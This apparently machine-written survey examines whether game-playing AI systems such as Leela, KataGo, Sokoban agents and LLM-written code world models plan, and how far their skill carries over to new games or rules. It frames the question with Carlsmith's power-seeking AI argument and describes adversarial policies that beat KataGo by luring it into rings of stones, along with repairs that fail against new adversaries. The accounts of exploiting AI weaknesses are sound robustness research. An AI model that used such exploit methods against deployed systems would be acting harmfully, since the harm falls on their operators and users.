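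A test with Fischer random chess shows how closely the network's skill depends on familiar positions. This variant shuffles the starting back-row pieces, but they move as usual. A version of the network with 9 million parameters fell from a rating of 2,054 to 1,539. Rules code would need only small changes for Fischer random chess, so this narrow competence comes from the training data, much as AlphaGo's difficulty with an unfamiliar komi did.

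Later work has not removed the dependence on search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another transformer that plays without search. It was trained to choose moves in any position, with Stockfish again supplying the training targets. The networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela project, are stronger than DeepMind's at a similar size and need less computation. The Leela developers aimed for playing strength and adapted their networks to chess, whereas Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well a plain transformer could imitate a search.

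### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Good moves alone can't show whether a network looks ahead or has learned many rules of thumb. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the inside of a Leela network, a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White mates with a rook on h4. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when choosing the knight move.

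The researchers tested this with *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for instance with one piece removed. They copied the numbers for a single square at a single layer from the altered run into the original one and measured how the probability of the right move changed. In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square of the player's *next* move (h4 in the example) reduced that probability, on average, by the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the square of the first move and the altered square, even the most important other square had far less effect.

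They also found a component in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the later square back to the earlier one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero reduced the probability of the right move by an amount at least equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. They then trained a *probe*, a simple model that reads the network's internal numbers, to predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply, and it was right 92 per cent of the time. On a network with random weights, a probe identified even the target square only 15 per cent of the time, so the probe wasn't working out the moves by itself.

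This is good evidence of look-ahead in difficult puzzles with one clearly best line, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a tree search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network considers more than one line and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

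The network sometimes has the right move in a middle layer but outputs a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) read off the move the network would choose after each layer and found 8,648 puzzles where this happened, although the look-ahead described by Jenner and colleagues was working normally. The correct moves were mostly sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. When the researchers pushed its internal numbers away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

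Sandmann and colleagues conclude that habits from training can override a calculation the network has already made. MuZero's policy prior has a similar effect, but it acts from outside the calculation, steering the search away from moves that seldom worked before. Leela's value network rated the position after the right move above the position after the chosen move in 97 per cent of these puzzles. Looking one move ahead with the value network would therefore correct most of the errors, which helps explain why even a small search adds so many Elo points.

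Leela's network learned from games in which a tree search chose the moves. A defender of the strong form can therefore argue, as they do about AlphaZero's network, that its look-ahead might be a compressed copy of a search over coded rules.

### Sokoban agents that never had a search to copy

That reply doesn't work for the agents in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). Their main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents learned only by playing and receiving rewards, with no rules simulator to search, no separate model, and no search to imitate.

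The best all-round agent was a recurrent network, which keeps internal numbers from one move to the next. It runs through its three layers three times before each move. After a billion steps of training on 900,000 four-box puzzles, it solved 99 per cent of puzzles it had not seen. An agent with a built-in procedure for simulating future steps solved 84 per cent. With seven boxes, the recurrent agent's performance fell by 3.5 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the other agent. Giving the recurrent agent up to ten extra steps to compute before its first move raised its success on harder puzzles by about 5 per cent.

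Guez and colleagues treated these results as signs of planning, which they defined by three behaviours: coping with new situations, learning from little data and using extra time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent of the same design. For each square of the grid, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which a box would next leave it. Probes given the agent's internal numbers did far better than probes given the puzzle. Together, the predictions made from the internal numbers formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which improved when the agent had more time.

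The researchers then changed the agent's plans in puzzles they had designed with a short and a long route. They added numbers taken from the probes to the agent's internal state, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long one as part of the plan. Doing this in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. With random numbers of similar size, the rates were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. The plans therefore cause the agent's moves. The agent seems to build them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once, whereas AlphaZero's search only runs forwards. Bush and colleagues also show examples of the agent revising its plan when walls appear or disappear, a change it never met in training.

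Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used more difficult puzzles. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Changing a box's planned direction had the intended effect in 49.3 per cent of cases on average. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted cases where at least one of the other directions worked without creating an obvious dead end.

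The researchers also tested whether the skill generalizes to grids of other sizes. The network's last stage accepts only 10-by-10 grids, so they replaced it with probes that read the next move from grids of any size.

| Size of puzzle | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 by 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

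The puzzles came from public collections and often differed from the training puzzles in other ways too. This may be why the agent failed at more than half of even the small ones. In a simple but long zigzag corridor, it succeeded on every grid up to 15 by 15 and failed on all larger ones, no matter how much time it had.

A second study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced this limit to particular weights. It found that 59 of the network's 96 internal maps of the grid store planned movements. Erasing what these maps had retained from earlier steps lowered the share of solved puzzles by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The weights that connect the maps extend a planned path one square at a time in the right direction, so they contain part of a learned model of how moves change the puzzle.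 When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and deletes the last few steps, which lets another path take over. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 stabilised longer paths, and the agent then solved a 40-by-40 puzzle. The planning method was evidently general enough to work beyond the training puzzles, but the strength of its signals had been fitted to them.

### Does a network without tree search plan at all?

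Before most of these studies appeared, a reviewer of Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI argued that AlphaGo plans only when its tree search is switched on. The search simulates the results of different moves, and running it for longer can improve the program's choice. The network alone gives an answer fixed by its training, so extra time doesn't help. The reviewer allowed that one pass through a network might contain something like a search, but thought this would take a very large number of layers, far more than the eight or so in AlphaGo's network.

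Carlsmith uses a looser definition, under which a system plans if something like an internal simulation helps determine what it does. A network without a separate search could do this in principle, though Carlsmith agreed that a shallow network could not do much planning of this kind. Carlsmith thinks this looser kind of planning already matters for safety, because a system that simulates consequences may find that gaining power would serve its goals. The reviewer's stricter kind adds the danger that someone can make a system more capable just by letting it compute for longer.

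Layer count turned out to be a weak argument. AlphaGo Zero's larger network has 79 layers, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, and Leela's look-ahead fits into 15. The Sokoban agent computes only nine layers per move, but it can carry a plan from one move to the next. It also passes the reviewer's stricter test, since it solves more puzzles when it has more time. Leela's network plans only in Carlsmith's sense, because a single pass always takes the same number of steps.

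*Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer*, a 2023 post by the LessWrong user faul sname, interprets AlphaGo's value network and playouts as judging moves by their consequences, and the policy network as an "adaptation executor", which plays what is normal in a position without aiming at anything. On this interpretation, it was surprising that adding the policy network made AlphaGo stronger than judging consequences alone. One reply suggested that the policy network only saves computation, and that AlphaGo would improve without it if the search had about 40 times as much computing power.

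Nobody in the discussion tested this, and there is some reason to doubt it. When Hamrick and colleagues ran MuZero's search without its policy network, performance collapsed because the value network was inaccurate on the unusual positions the search reached. The studies of Leela also make the post's division less clear. A policy network can itself contain look-ahead, so "what is normal here" may already take consequences into account.

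### Still inside one game

The Sokoban agents come closest to a fair test of the strong form. They plan, although no search program ran during training or play and they had no simulator to look ahead with. If the strong form is right, they should consider more than AlphaZero does. But in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed, the maps they could interpret represent boxes, targets, the agent and its planned movements. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 maps, so the network might also represent something else, but neither their studies nor those by Bush and colleagues report behaviour directed at anything outside the puzzle.

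In one small exception, the agent learned to give itself more time to compute. It sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a puzzle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. Letting the agent compute for six steps without penalty at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they trained new versions that lost less reward for standing still than for moving, these versions replaced much of the walking with waiting.

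A wasted step gives the player's network another round of computation, but the rules of Sokoban don't include this effect, so a search over the coded rules would count only the penalty for the step. This gives the strong form some support, as the fault in Q\*bert did. A commenter on Shah's post had suggested that training could reinforce a way of playing because it gives a program more resources to compute with, and the circling is a modest example. But the agent need not represent its own computation for this to happen. Walking in circles led to more solved puzzles, and training reinforced it, so the weak form and the rival explanation can account for it just as well.

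The test is also limited by what the agents could observe and do. Their input was a picture of the puzzle, most of them had only four possible moves, and all their rewards came from a hand-written Sokoban program. Chess networks without search are limited in the same way, and they also learned from search programs. Such agents have almost nothing outside the game to learn about, whether or not they search a simulator. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that search makes these systems narrow, but they don't show how broad a network's plans would become if its training environment contained more than one game.

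## One network for many rules and games, 2019 to 2026

Most of the systems described so far trained on one game at a time, which alone could explain their narrowness. Several researchers have kept AlphaZero's kind of search but trained programs on more board sizes, rule sets or games. If the simulator ties a program to one game, this wider training should achieve little while the program still searches over exact rules.

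### How KataGo handles different boards and rules

The Go program KataGo uses the exact rules in its search, as AlphaZero does. But a single KataGo network plays on every board from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19 and under several versions of the rules. Its developer, Wu (2019), notes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that almost all major copies of AlphaZero for Go had hard-coded the board size and rules.

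Convolution makes part of this easy, because its small filters can slide over a grid of any size. The difficulty comes in layers that combine information from the whole board, since these normally expect a fixed number of points. KataGo's network summarises the board instead. For each plane of numbers inside the network, a *global pooling* layer calculates

m,  m · (b − 14) / 10,  and the largest value in the plane

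where m is the plane's average and b is the width of the board. This gives three numbers per plane on any board. If m is 0.2, the second number is −0.1 on a 9-by-9 board and +0.1 on a 19-by-19 board, so later layers can treat small and large boards differently.

The network receives the rules as input. Besides the planes that show the stones, it gets ten numbers about the whole game. One is the komi divided by 15, two encode the rule against repeating a position, and another shows whether players may capture their own stones. In self-play, the program picks these rules at random for each game, and the simulator enforces them. A position may be won with a komi of 0.5 and lost with 7.5, so the network can predict results accurately only if it uses this input.

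Wu also varied the board size, komi and handicaps in the training games. After the first two days, half of the games used the full 19-by-19 board, and the rest used smaller boards, with the smallest the least common. The komi was usually close to 7, but Wu drew it from a much wider range in 5% of games. Another 5% were handicap games. AlphaGo's value network had trained with a single komi.

KataGo played strongly despite this variety. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, it beat ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, in 239 of 400 games with equal search. Its training used about a fiftieth as much computation as ELF OpenGo's.

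Marcus had complained that a person can play Go on a board of another size and AlphaZero can't. KataGo overcame much of this limitation while still using a simulator in its search, so the rules code did not tie AlphaZero to one board. A person is still more flexible, because KataGo's inputs describe only the rule options Wu provided. If someone invented a rule that let stones capture diagonally, a programmer could add it to the simulator, but the network would have no input for it and would not have trained on it.

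KataGo also plays on boards larger than any in its training. A post in the forum thread *Large board go (21x21 and up)* reports that networks trained on boards up to 19 by 19 "seem to work okay" on boards up to 29 by 29. Another thread, *Game programs for boards more than 19x19*, compares an official network with one that a user trained on large boards. Both ran 1,000 simulations per move, which KataGo calls *visits*. The specialised network was stronger by about 25 Elo points at 19 by 19, 200 at 25 by 25 and 600 at 29 by 29, where it won 395 of 405 games. Both had the exact rules, so the growing gap must come from what the networks had learned.

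A network trained on many board sizes can be weaker than a specialized one, even on a size it was trained on. According to a KataGo announcement, a network fine-tuned on 9-by-9 games is much stronger on that board than the main networks. In Wu's 2019 run, only about one game in a hundred used a board that small. KataGo's May 2026 release notes still direct users to special networks for 9 by 9 and for anything above 19 by 19.

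### Chess variants and formal rules languages

DeepMind took a different approach to new rules in chess. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) examined nine variants with small changes, such as a ban on castling or a rule that makes stalemate a win. They defined each variant by changing the simulator and kept the algorithm and its settings the same, but they trained a new network from scratch for a million steps on each variant.

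They wanted to learn how each rule change affects good play, and separate networks suited that purpose. Their results also suggest why a network for ordinary chess would misjudge the variants. The values of the pieces differed between variants. In "torpedo" chess, where a pawn may advance two squares from anywhere, White scored 54.0 per cent in games with a minute per move, compared with 50.8 per cent in ordinary chess. AlphaZero's input doesn't identify the variant, so a single network of this design could not adjust its estimates to the rules being used.

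KataGo and the chess study both used exact simulators and nearly the same search. KataGo's network can play under many rule sets because Wu trained it on them and let it tell them apart.

Programmers can also write a system that accepts the rules of almost any game. In *general game playing*, a field with an international competition from 2005 to 2016, a program receives a new game only just before playing it. *Regular Games* (2025) explains that the program gets either a description of the game in a formal language or a simulator.

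Goldwaser and Thielscher (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing*, adapted AlphaZero to this setting. They listed six assumptions in the original: the game has two players, they take turns, their roles are symmetrical, their interests are strictly opposed, the game has a board with a network designed for it, and the rules are known. They removed all but the last. Their program converts the formal rules into a circuit of true-or-false nodes, which computes the legal moves and the next position. The network takes the values of all the nodes as input, and the games they tested had between 1,000 and 5,000 nodes. The program also chooses the network's shape automatically. With 1,000 nodes, the layers shrink from 1,000 units to 500, 250, 125 and so on down to 50, then branch into separate outputs for each player.

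After only 400 games of self-play, the system won 49 or 50 of 50 games of small-board Breakthrough, in which players race pieces across the board, against a tree search that evaluated positions by random playouts. Both sides had two seconds per move. Goldwaser and Thielscher point out that Breakthrough is hard for such an opponent because it has many possible moves and random games take long to finish. The system's advantage was smaller in Connect-4.

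The program as a whole is much more general than AlphaZero because it can read any set of rules and learn the game, although people still supply the rules. Each trained network is as specialised as AlphaZero's. Its input size depends on the circuit for one game, and training starts afresh for every game, so the system has no skill at a game before it practises.

### Transfer between games in Ludii

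In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested whether skill at one game helps with another. They used Ludii, a system with more than 500 board games, which suits such tests because it describes the pieces and moves of all its games in a common format. They trained AlphaZero-style networks for 20 hours on one game and moved them to another, matching inputs and outputs by meaning. For example, the plane for one player's stones in Hex corresponds to the plane for that player's stones in Go. Global pooling again handled differences in board size.

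In the first tests, the transferred network had not practiced the new game. It played 300 games against a network that had trained on that game, and Ludii supplied the exact rules.

| Transfer without further training | Share of games won |
|---|---|
| Same game, smaller board to larger | Often above 50%, up to 100% |
| Same game, larger board to smaller | Mostly below 50%, but often above 0% |
| Same game, new board shape or winning condition | Mostly near 0% |
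| One game to a different game | Mostly near 0% |
| Several line-making games to Connect 6 | Above 30% |
| Three forms of shogi to Hasami Shogi | 20 to 50% |
| Minishogi to Shogi | 97% |

The best results need some caution because games on small boards run faster, so a network gets more training on them in 20 hours. A network trained on a small board can therefore beat one trained on the large board partly because the large-board network is undertrained. The extra training probably also helped the Minishogi network, and a Shogi network trained for only 20 hours is far below AlphaZero's level. Even so, the transferred networks had evidently learned something that works on boards they had not been trained on.

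Soemers and colleagues then trained the transferred networks for another 20 hours on the new game. Many ended up playing about as well as networks trained only on that game, and some were stronger, particularly in games about making lines. But earlier training on Diagonal Hex made several networks worse at Hex. They lost most of their games, even though they had trained for twice as long in total as their opponents. Only diagonal connections count in Diagonal Hex, while only orthogonal ones count in Hex. Ties are also common in some forms of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex, so the value network had been trained to predict the wrong results.

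The exact simulator was available throughout, so its presence can't explain why learning Minishogi first helped with Shogi while learning Diagonal Hex first hurt performance at Hex. The similarity between the old and new games is a better explanation.

### A flaw in KataGo

A network can also lack relevant experience within the game it trained on. KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary games, yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an opponent that beats it without playing good Go. The researchers trained this adversary only to win against a fixed copy of KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that it won 97 per cent of games against a 2022 network that ran 4,096 visits per move, although human amateurs can beat the adversary.

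The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, and KataGo doesn't defend in time. A human player can easily avoid the loss. One of the researchers learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's simulator handles the capture correctly when the search reaches it, but until then the search relies on the value network. Suppose the network puts KataGo's chance of winning at 0.98 in a position where the ring is already doomed. If one simulation in a hundred reaches the capture and returns a loss, the average falls only to about 0.97, which does little to shift the search toward defensive moves. More search makes the attack harder, but the adversary could still win some games when KataGo ran ten million visits per move.

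Wu suggested that convolution was the cause, because a network built from local filters might learn to judge whether a group is safe in a way that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which doesn't depend on local filters. A new adversary beat it too, so convolution is not the cause. The researchers now suspect self-play, because when both sides overrate the same kind of ring, neither has a reason to attack it, and it is rarely captured in training games.

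They also examined two attempts to supply the missing experience. Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started some self-play games from positions with such rings, at first 0.08 per cent of games and later a few tenths of a per cent. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive method, alternately training an adversary and a defender over nine rounds. Both methods worked well against the attacks used in training. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the repaired networks.

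| KataGo-type network | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network with more search | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer, no repair | 65,536 | 78% |

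The figures for December 2023 with more search come from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary. The table can't be used to rank the repairs because the adversaries differ, but it shows that none was complete. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs only 64 visits to be superhuman.

Another adversary exploited a different weakness by inducing KataGo to give up two stones for nothing, in a position where the rule against repetition then stopped KataGo from recapturing. KataGo misjudged the consequences of this rule even though the simulator enforced it, the network's input marked the forbidden moves, and KataGo had trained with the rule in force. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it worked less well against longer searches.

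The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, but people were still discussing the weakness in August 2026. Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to play foolishly, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This is a player's account, not a controlled test. A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo, the strongest human professional, had become the first person to beat KataGo in an official game, but he had a two-stone head start, as 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

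The flaw complicates the weak form of the objection. KataGo's environment allowed every legal position, including all the rings, but its competence depended on which positions came up in its games. The rival explanation fits the original network, since rings would rarely have helped it predict the result of a self-play game. It fits the repaired networks less well, because rings decided many of their training games and the networks still failed when the shape or the stones inside it changed. They had relevant experience but did not learn the general idea that human amateurs learn from such experience.

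### Learned models trained on several games

MuZero learned a separate model for each game, and some of its successors share one model between games. *UniZero* (2024) redesigns MuZero's learned model. With a separate agent trained on each Atari game, it reports better scores than a reproduction of MuZero in 15 of 26 games.

ScaleZero, the system in *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), trains one model on many tasks together. Its tests include four text adventures, where the player reads a description and chooses a command. Detective has at most 12 commands to choose from and ends within 100 steps, while Zork1 has up to 55 commands and 500 steps. On most of the four games, the shared model did about as well as UniZero agents that each trained on a single game. It learned three faster. On Zork1, the hardest, it fell behind at first and caught up after about 150,000 steps.

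ScaleZero's developers suggest that the games share vocabulary and routines, so practice at one helps the network rule out useless commands in another. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only four games, with two runs of each experiment. The slow start on Zork1 might reflect *interference*, where a change to the shared weights improves one task and harms another, but a hard game could also need more practice.

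Anand and colleagues got a less favourable result in their robot-arm experiments. MuZero agents trained on 45 tasks did worse than agents trained on ten, both on the tasks they had practised and on new ones. Interference between tasks may explain part of the drop on practised tasks, though the larger set may also have contained harder tasks. Training on more tasks did not by itself produce an agent that could handle unfamiliar ones. ScaleZero's text-adventure results come from games it trained on, so they don't show how it would do on a new one.

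### Whether the simulator or the training made the difference

DeepMind's chess networks and KataGo all use exact simulators, but each chess network was made for one variant, while KataGo handles many board sizes and rule sets. Systems with learned models also vary in breadth, from MuZero's separate networks to ScaleZero's shared one. In both groups, systems became more broadly competent when researchers trained them on more variety and designed the network to accept it. Replacing the exact simulator with a learned model was neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

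The comparison lacks a study that trained a single network on many distinct games while its search had the exact rules of each. KataGo's rule sets are all forms of Go, Soemers and colleagues transferred networks from one distinct game to another, and Goldwaser and Thielscher trained a new network for each game. Most of the Ludii results agree with the strong form's prediction of little transfer, but under both other positions, a network should also do badly at a game it was never trained on.

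The networks' skill extended a little beyond their training. Networks trained on small boards played well on larger ones, and one trained on Minishogi could play Shogi. A strict version of the rival explanation would rule this out. Skill carried over less as the new game differed more from the old one, as KataGo's results on 25-by-25 and 29-by-29 boards show.

The systems' scope did not widen in the same way. A KataGo network on an unfamiliar board still evaluates only Go positions and moves, and its adversaries win by placing stones. Even ScaleZero's text adventures, which describe places and objects in words, were closed programs with a fixed list of commands at each step. Training on more games let these systems become good at more tasks, but nothing in that training encouraged them to represent the computer or the people running them.

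## Language models that write the rules or play without them, 2023 to 2026

KataGo trained only on Go, and ScaleZero only on a fixed list of tasks. A language model first trains on an enormous amount of text about most things people write about, including rulebooks, game records and computer code. Language models are therefore the closest available test of what broad training does. They can also write a rules simulator, so an engineer no longer has to program the game for a system to search over explicit rules.

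### A simulator written from a rulebook

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write simulators, which they call *code world models*, for ten games. For each game, the model received the rules in ordinary English and records of five sample games. Earlier general game-playing programs needed a person to supply a simulator or write the rules in a formal language.

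The language model writes Python functions that compute the next state, the legal moves, the rewards, what each player can see, and the probabilities of chance events such as dice rolls. The first three correspond to f, A and r in the AlphaGo paper. The first draft often contains mistakes, so the system turns every recorded move into a set of tests. Suppose a recorded game of Connect Four includes a disc dropped into an empty column. If the code leaves the disc in the top row, the test fails because the recorded board has it in the bottom row. The language model then receives the error report and writes a new version.

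The share of tests that the code passes is its *transition accuracy*. Repairs continue until the accuracy reaches 100 per cent or the language model uses up its budget of about 500 calls. Lehrach and colleagues tried two ways of organising the repairs. In one, the language model repairs a single program in one long conversation. In the other, the system keeps a tree of versions and chooses which to repair next, preferring those that pass many tests or have had few repairs. The tree method did slightly better overall because it can abandon a bad line of repairs. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) had already used a variant of Monte Carlo tree search to guide such repairs, but only for environments without hidden information or strategic opponents.

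The tests come from recorded play, so a code world model can reproduce errors in the recordings, as MuZero's learned model can. If the training environment wrongly recorded a win after some move, the code would pass its tests only if it returned the same win. Unlike with MuZero's model, anyone can read the code and find the line responsible.

MCTS then uses the finished program to run 1,000 simulations per move, without a policy or value network. It evaluates a new position either by playing ten random games from it, much like AlphaGo's playouts, or by using a formula the language model wrote. Nobody has correct answers to test these formulas against, so the system generates several and plays them against each other in its own simulator. The formulas improved play in only two of the ten games tested.

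### Hidden cards

Five of the games hide information from the players. In a simplified poker game with a jack, a queen and a king, a player who holds the king knows only that the opponent has one of the other two. The search starts each simulation by picking a possible card for the opponent. It averages results across simulations that look the same to the player, so it has to choose the same move whether the opponent holds the queen or the jack.

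The language model also has to write the code that makes these guesses. To test a guess, the system runs it through the simulator and checks that it reproduces what the player saw. This confirms that the guess is possible but doesn't measure how likely it is. An opponent who bets heavily is more likely to hold the queen, but a function that guesses queen and jack equally often would pass every test.

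In most of the experiments, the language model saw all the cards after each sample game, a setting Lehrach and colleagues call "open deck". In a harder "closed deck" version, it received only what one player had seen, so the system could no longer test how hidden states change, only whether the guesses and the simulator together reproduced the player's observations. In Bargaining, a negotiation game, the share of guesses that passed on new games fell from 100 to 67 per cent. The agent still scored slightly more than Gemini.

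### How well the generated simulators played

Lehrach and colleagues invented four of the games, so the language model could not have seen code for them during training. They measured each simulator's accuracy on 10,000 moves from 100 new games. Then they played the agent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the same rules and sample games and chose its moves directly. The table combines 100 games where the agent moved first with 100 where it moved second. The hidden-information results are for the open-deck setting.

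| Game | Invented | Accuracy of the code | Agent's result against Gemini | Games Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 100% | 5 wins, 195 draws | 0 |
| Connect Four | No | 100% | 200 wins | 3 |
| Backgammon | No | 99.9% | 200 wins | 200 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | Yes | 100% | 182 wins, 17 losses, 1 draw | 0 |
| Generalised chess | Yes | 100% | 200 wins | 189 |
| Quadranto (hidden information) | Yes | 100% | 166 wins, 26 losses, 8 draws | 16 |
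| Hand of War (hidden information) | Yes | 98.1% | 68 wins, 118 losses, 14 draws | 16 |
| Bargaining (hidden information) | No | 98.3% | 8.85 points to 4.02 on average | 1 |
| Leduc poker (hidden information) | No | 99.8% | +0.76 on average | 0 |
| Gin rummy (hidden information) | No | 75 to 79% | +122 on average | 199 |

The agent did at least as well as Gemini in nine of the ten games, but many of its wins came by forfeit and are weak evidence of planning. A player forfeited if it failed to give a legal move, and nobody told the players which moves were legal. Gemini forfeited every game of backgammon and nearly all the games of generalised chess and gin rummy. Connect Four, generalised tic-tac-toe and Quadranto are better evidence of stronger play because Gemini finished most of those games and still lost.

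The agent failed at gin rummy despite its large score. After 500 calls, the code still got at least a fifth of new moves wrong, which Lehrach and colleagues attribute to the game's complicated scoring. Against an opponent using the same search with the exact simulator, the agent forfeited 94 per cent of its games. Its average scores against all three opponents exactly match what forfeits worth 123 points each would give, so ordinary play apparently contributed nothing. In Hand of War, 50 of the agent's 118 losses to Gemini were forfeits.

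Results against the exact simulator are also mixed in the games without hidden information. Lehrach and colleagues describe the generated and exact simulators as similarly good. That is true of Connect Four, where the generated simulator won 97 of 200 games, and of generalised chess, where it won 67 and lost 60. In backgammon, however, it won only 15 of 200, although its code got 99.9 per cent of moves right. A high average accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee that a simulator is good enough for planning, which is the subject of *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026). In that paper's experiments, which cost about two dollars in total, a search over generated code again beat the same language model's direct play at Connect Four, by 29 games to 1.

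Lehrach and colleagues also used the generated code to train small networks for 10 million steps against an opponent that moved at random. The networks then played without search. They mostly lost to the search. In Connect Four, the network trained to move first won 92 of 100 games against Gemini, but the one trained to move second won only 2.

### What a generated simulator confines

In each of these games, the search is as narrow as AlphaZero's, because its tree contains only legal moves and game states. The objection attributes this narrowness to engineers, but here no engineer wrote the code for each game's rules. The researchers still decided what kind of thing the search would cover, because they asked for a game simulator and specified which functions its code must contain.

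The system as a whole has much broader abilities than its search. It can start playing a new game after a few calls to a language model, with no new training, whereas each AlphaZero network could play only one game. This is also becoming possible with smaller language models, the subject of *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026). An explicit simulator therefore limits the search that runs on it but doesn't make the rest of the system narrow. What the rest can consider depends on the language model and on what people let it do.

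This further weakens the strong form of the objection but doesn't affect its fourth premise. Language models can write exact simulators of Connect Four because its rules fit on a page. They already had trouble with gin rummy, and nobody has a set of rules that describes how a hospital or a city works.

### Chess without a simulator

Language models can also choose chess moves themselves. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, run a public contest called Game Arena to test how well they do this. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Game Arena* that the model gets the position and the previous moves as text, without a list of legal moves. It has four attempts to name a legal move and loses the game if all four fail. It can't use a chess program or any other tool.

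Each pair of models played 40 games. Among models available in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with a rating of 1,325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 1,297, OpenAI's o3 with 1,009 and GPT-5.2 with 933. Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. The scale sets the weakest model to zero, so these ratings can't be compared with human ones, but the differences between them can be read as usual. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, could expect about 90 per cent of the points against GPT-5.2. In Stockfish's evaluation, the models were roughly level in the opening and further apart in the middle of the game.

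Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, attributes the models' play to pattern recognition and "intuition", because they don't examine millions of positions as Stockfish does. The models mention ideas such as king safety and pawn structure in their written reasoning, but this is weaker evidence about how they choose moves than the experiments on Leela's network.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) introduces Queen, a language model specialised for chess. In a test from October 2026, Queen and general models each played 32 games against chess engines of known strength. Queen reached 2,697 on a scale tied to Lichess ratings. Based on the paper's expected win rates, Google's Gemini would rate roughly 2,200 and OpenAI's Sol roughly 2,070. Both would beat most people who play chess online, but they are far below the best programs.

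Queen's training repeatedly distilled the results of search into the language model, which raised its rating from 1,782 to 2,697 over seven rounds. AlphaZero's network learns from its own searches in a similar way. The general models' skill came with much wider training. But chess is a poor test of whether they can do without supplied rules, because their training text contains the rules many times over, along with huge numbers of games, some played by programs that search a simulator.

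### Games whose rules nobody explains

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, avoids this problem by using new games. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player gets a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what counts as winning by trying actions. The score compares the number of actions used on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game, and 100 per cent means matching people on every level.

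At first the models did very badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. One common failure was "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly identified what an action did but misidentified how the game as a whole worked.

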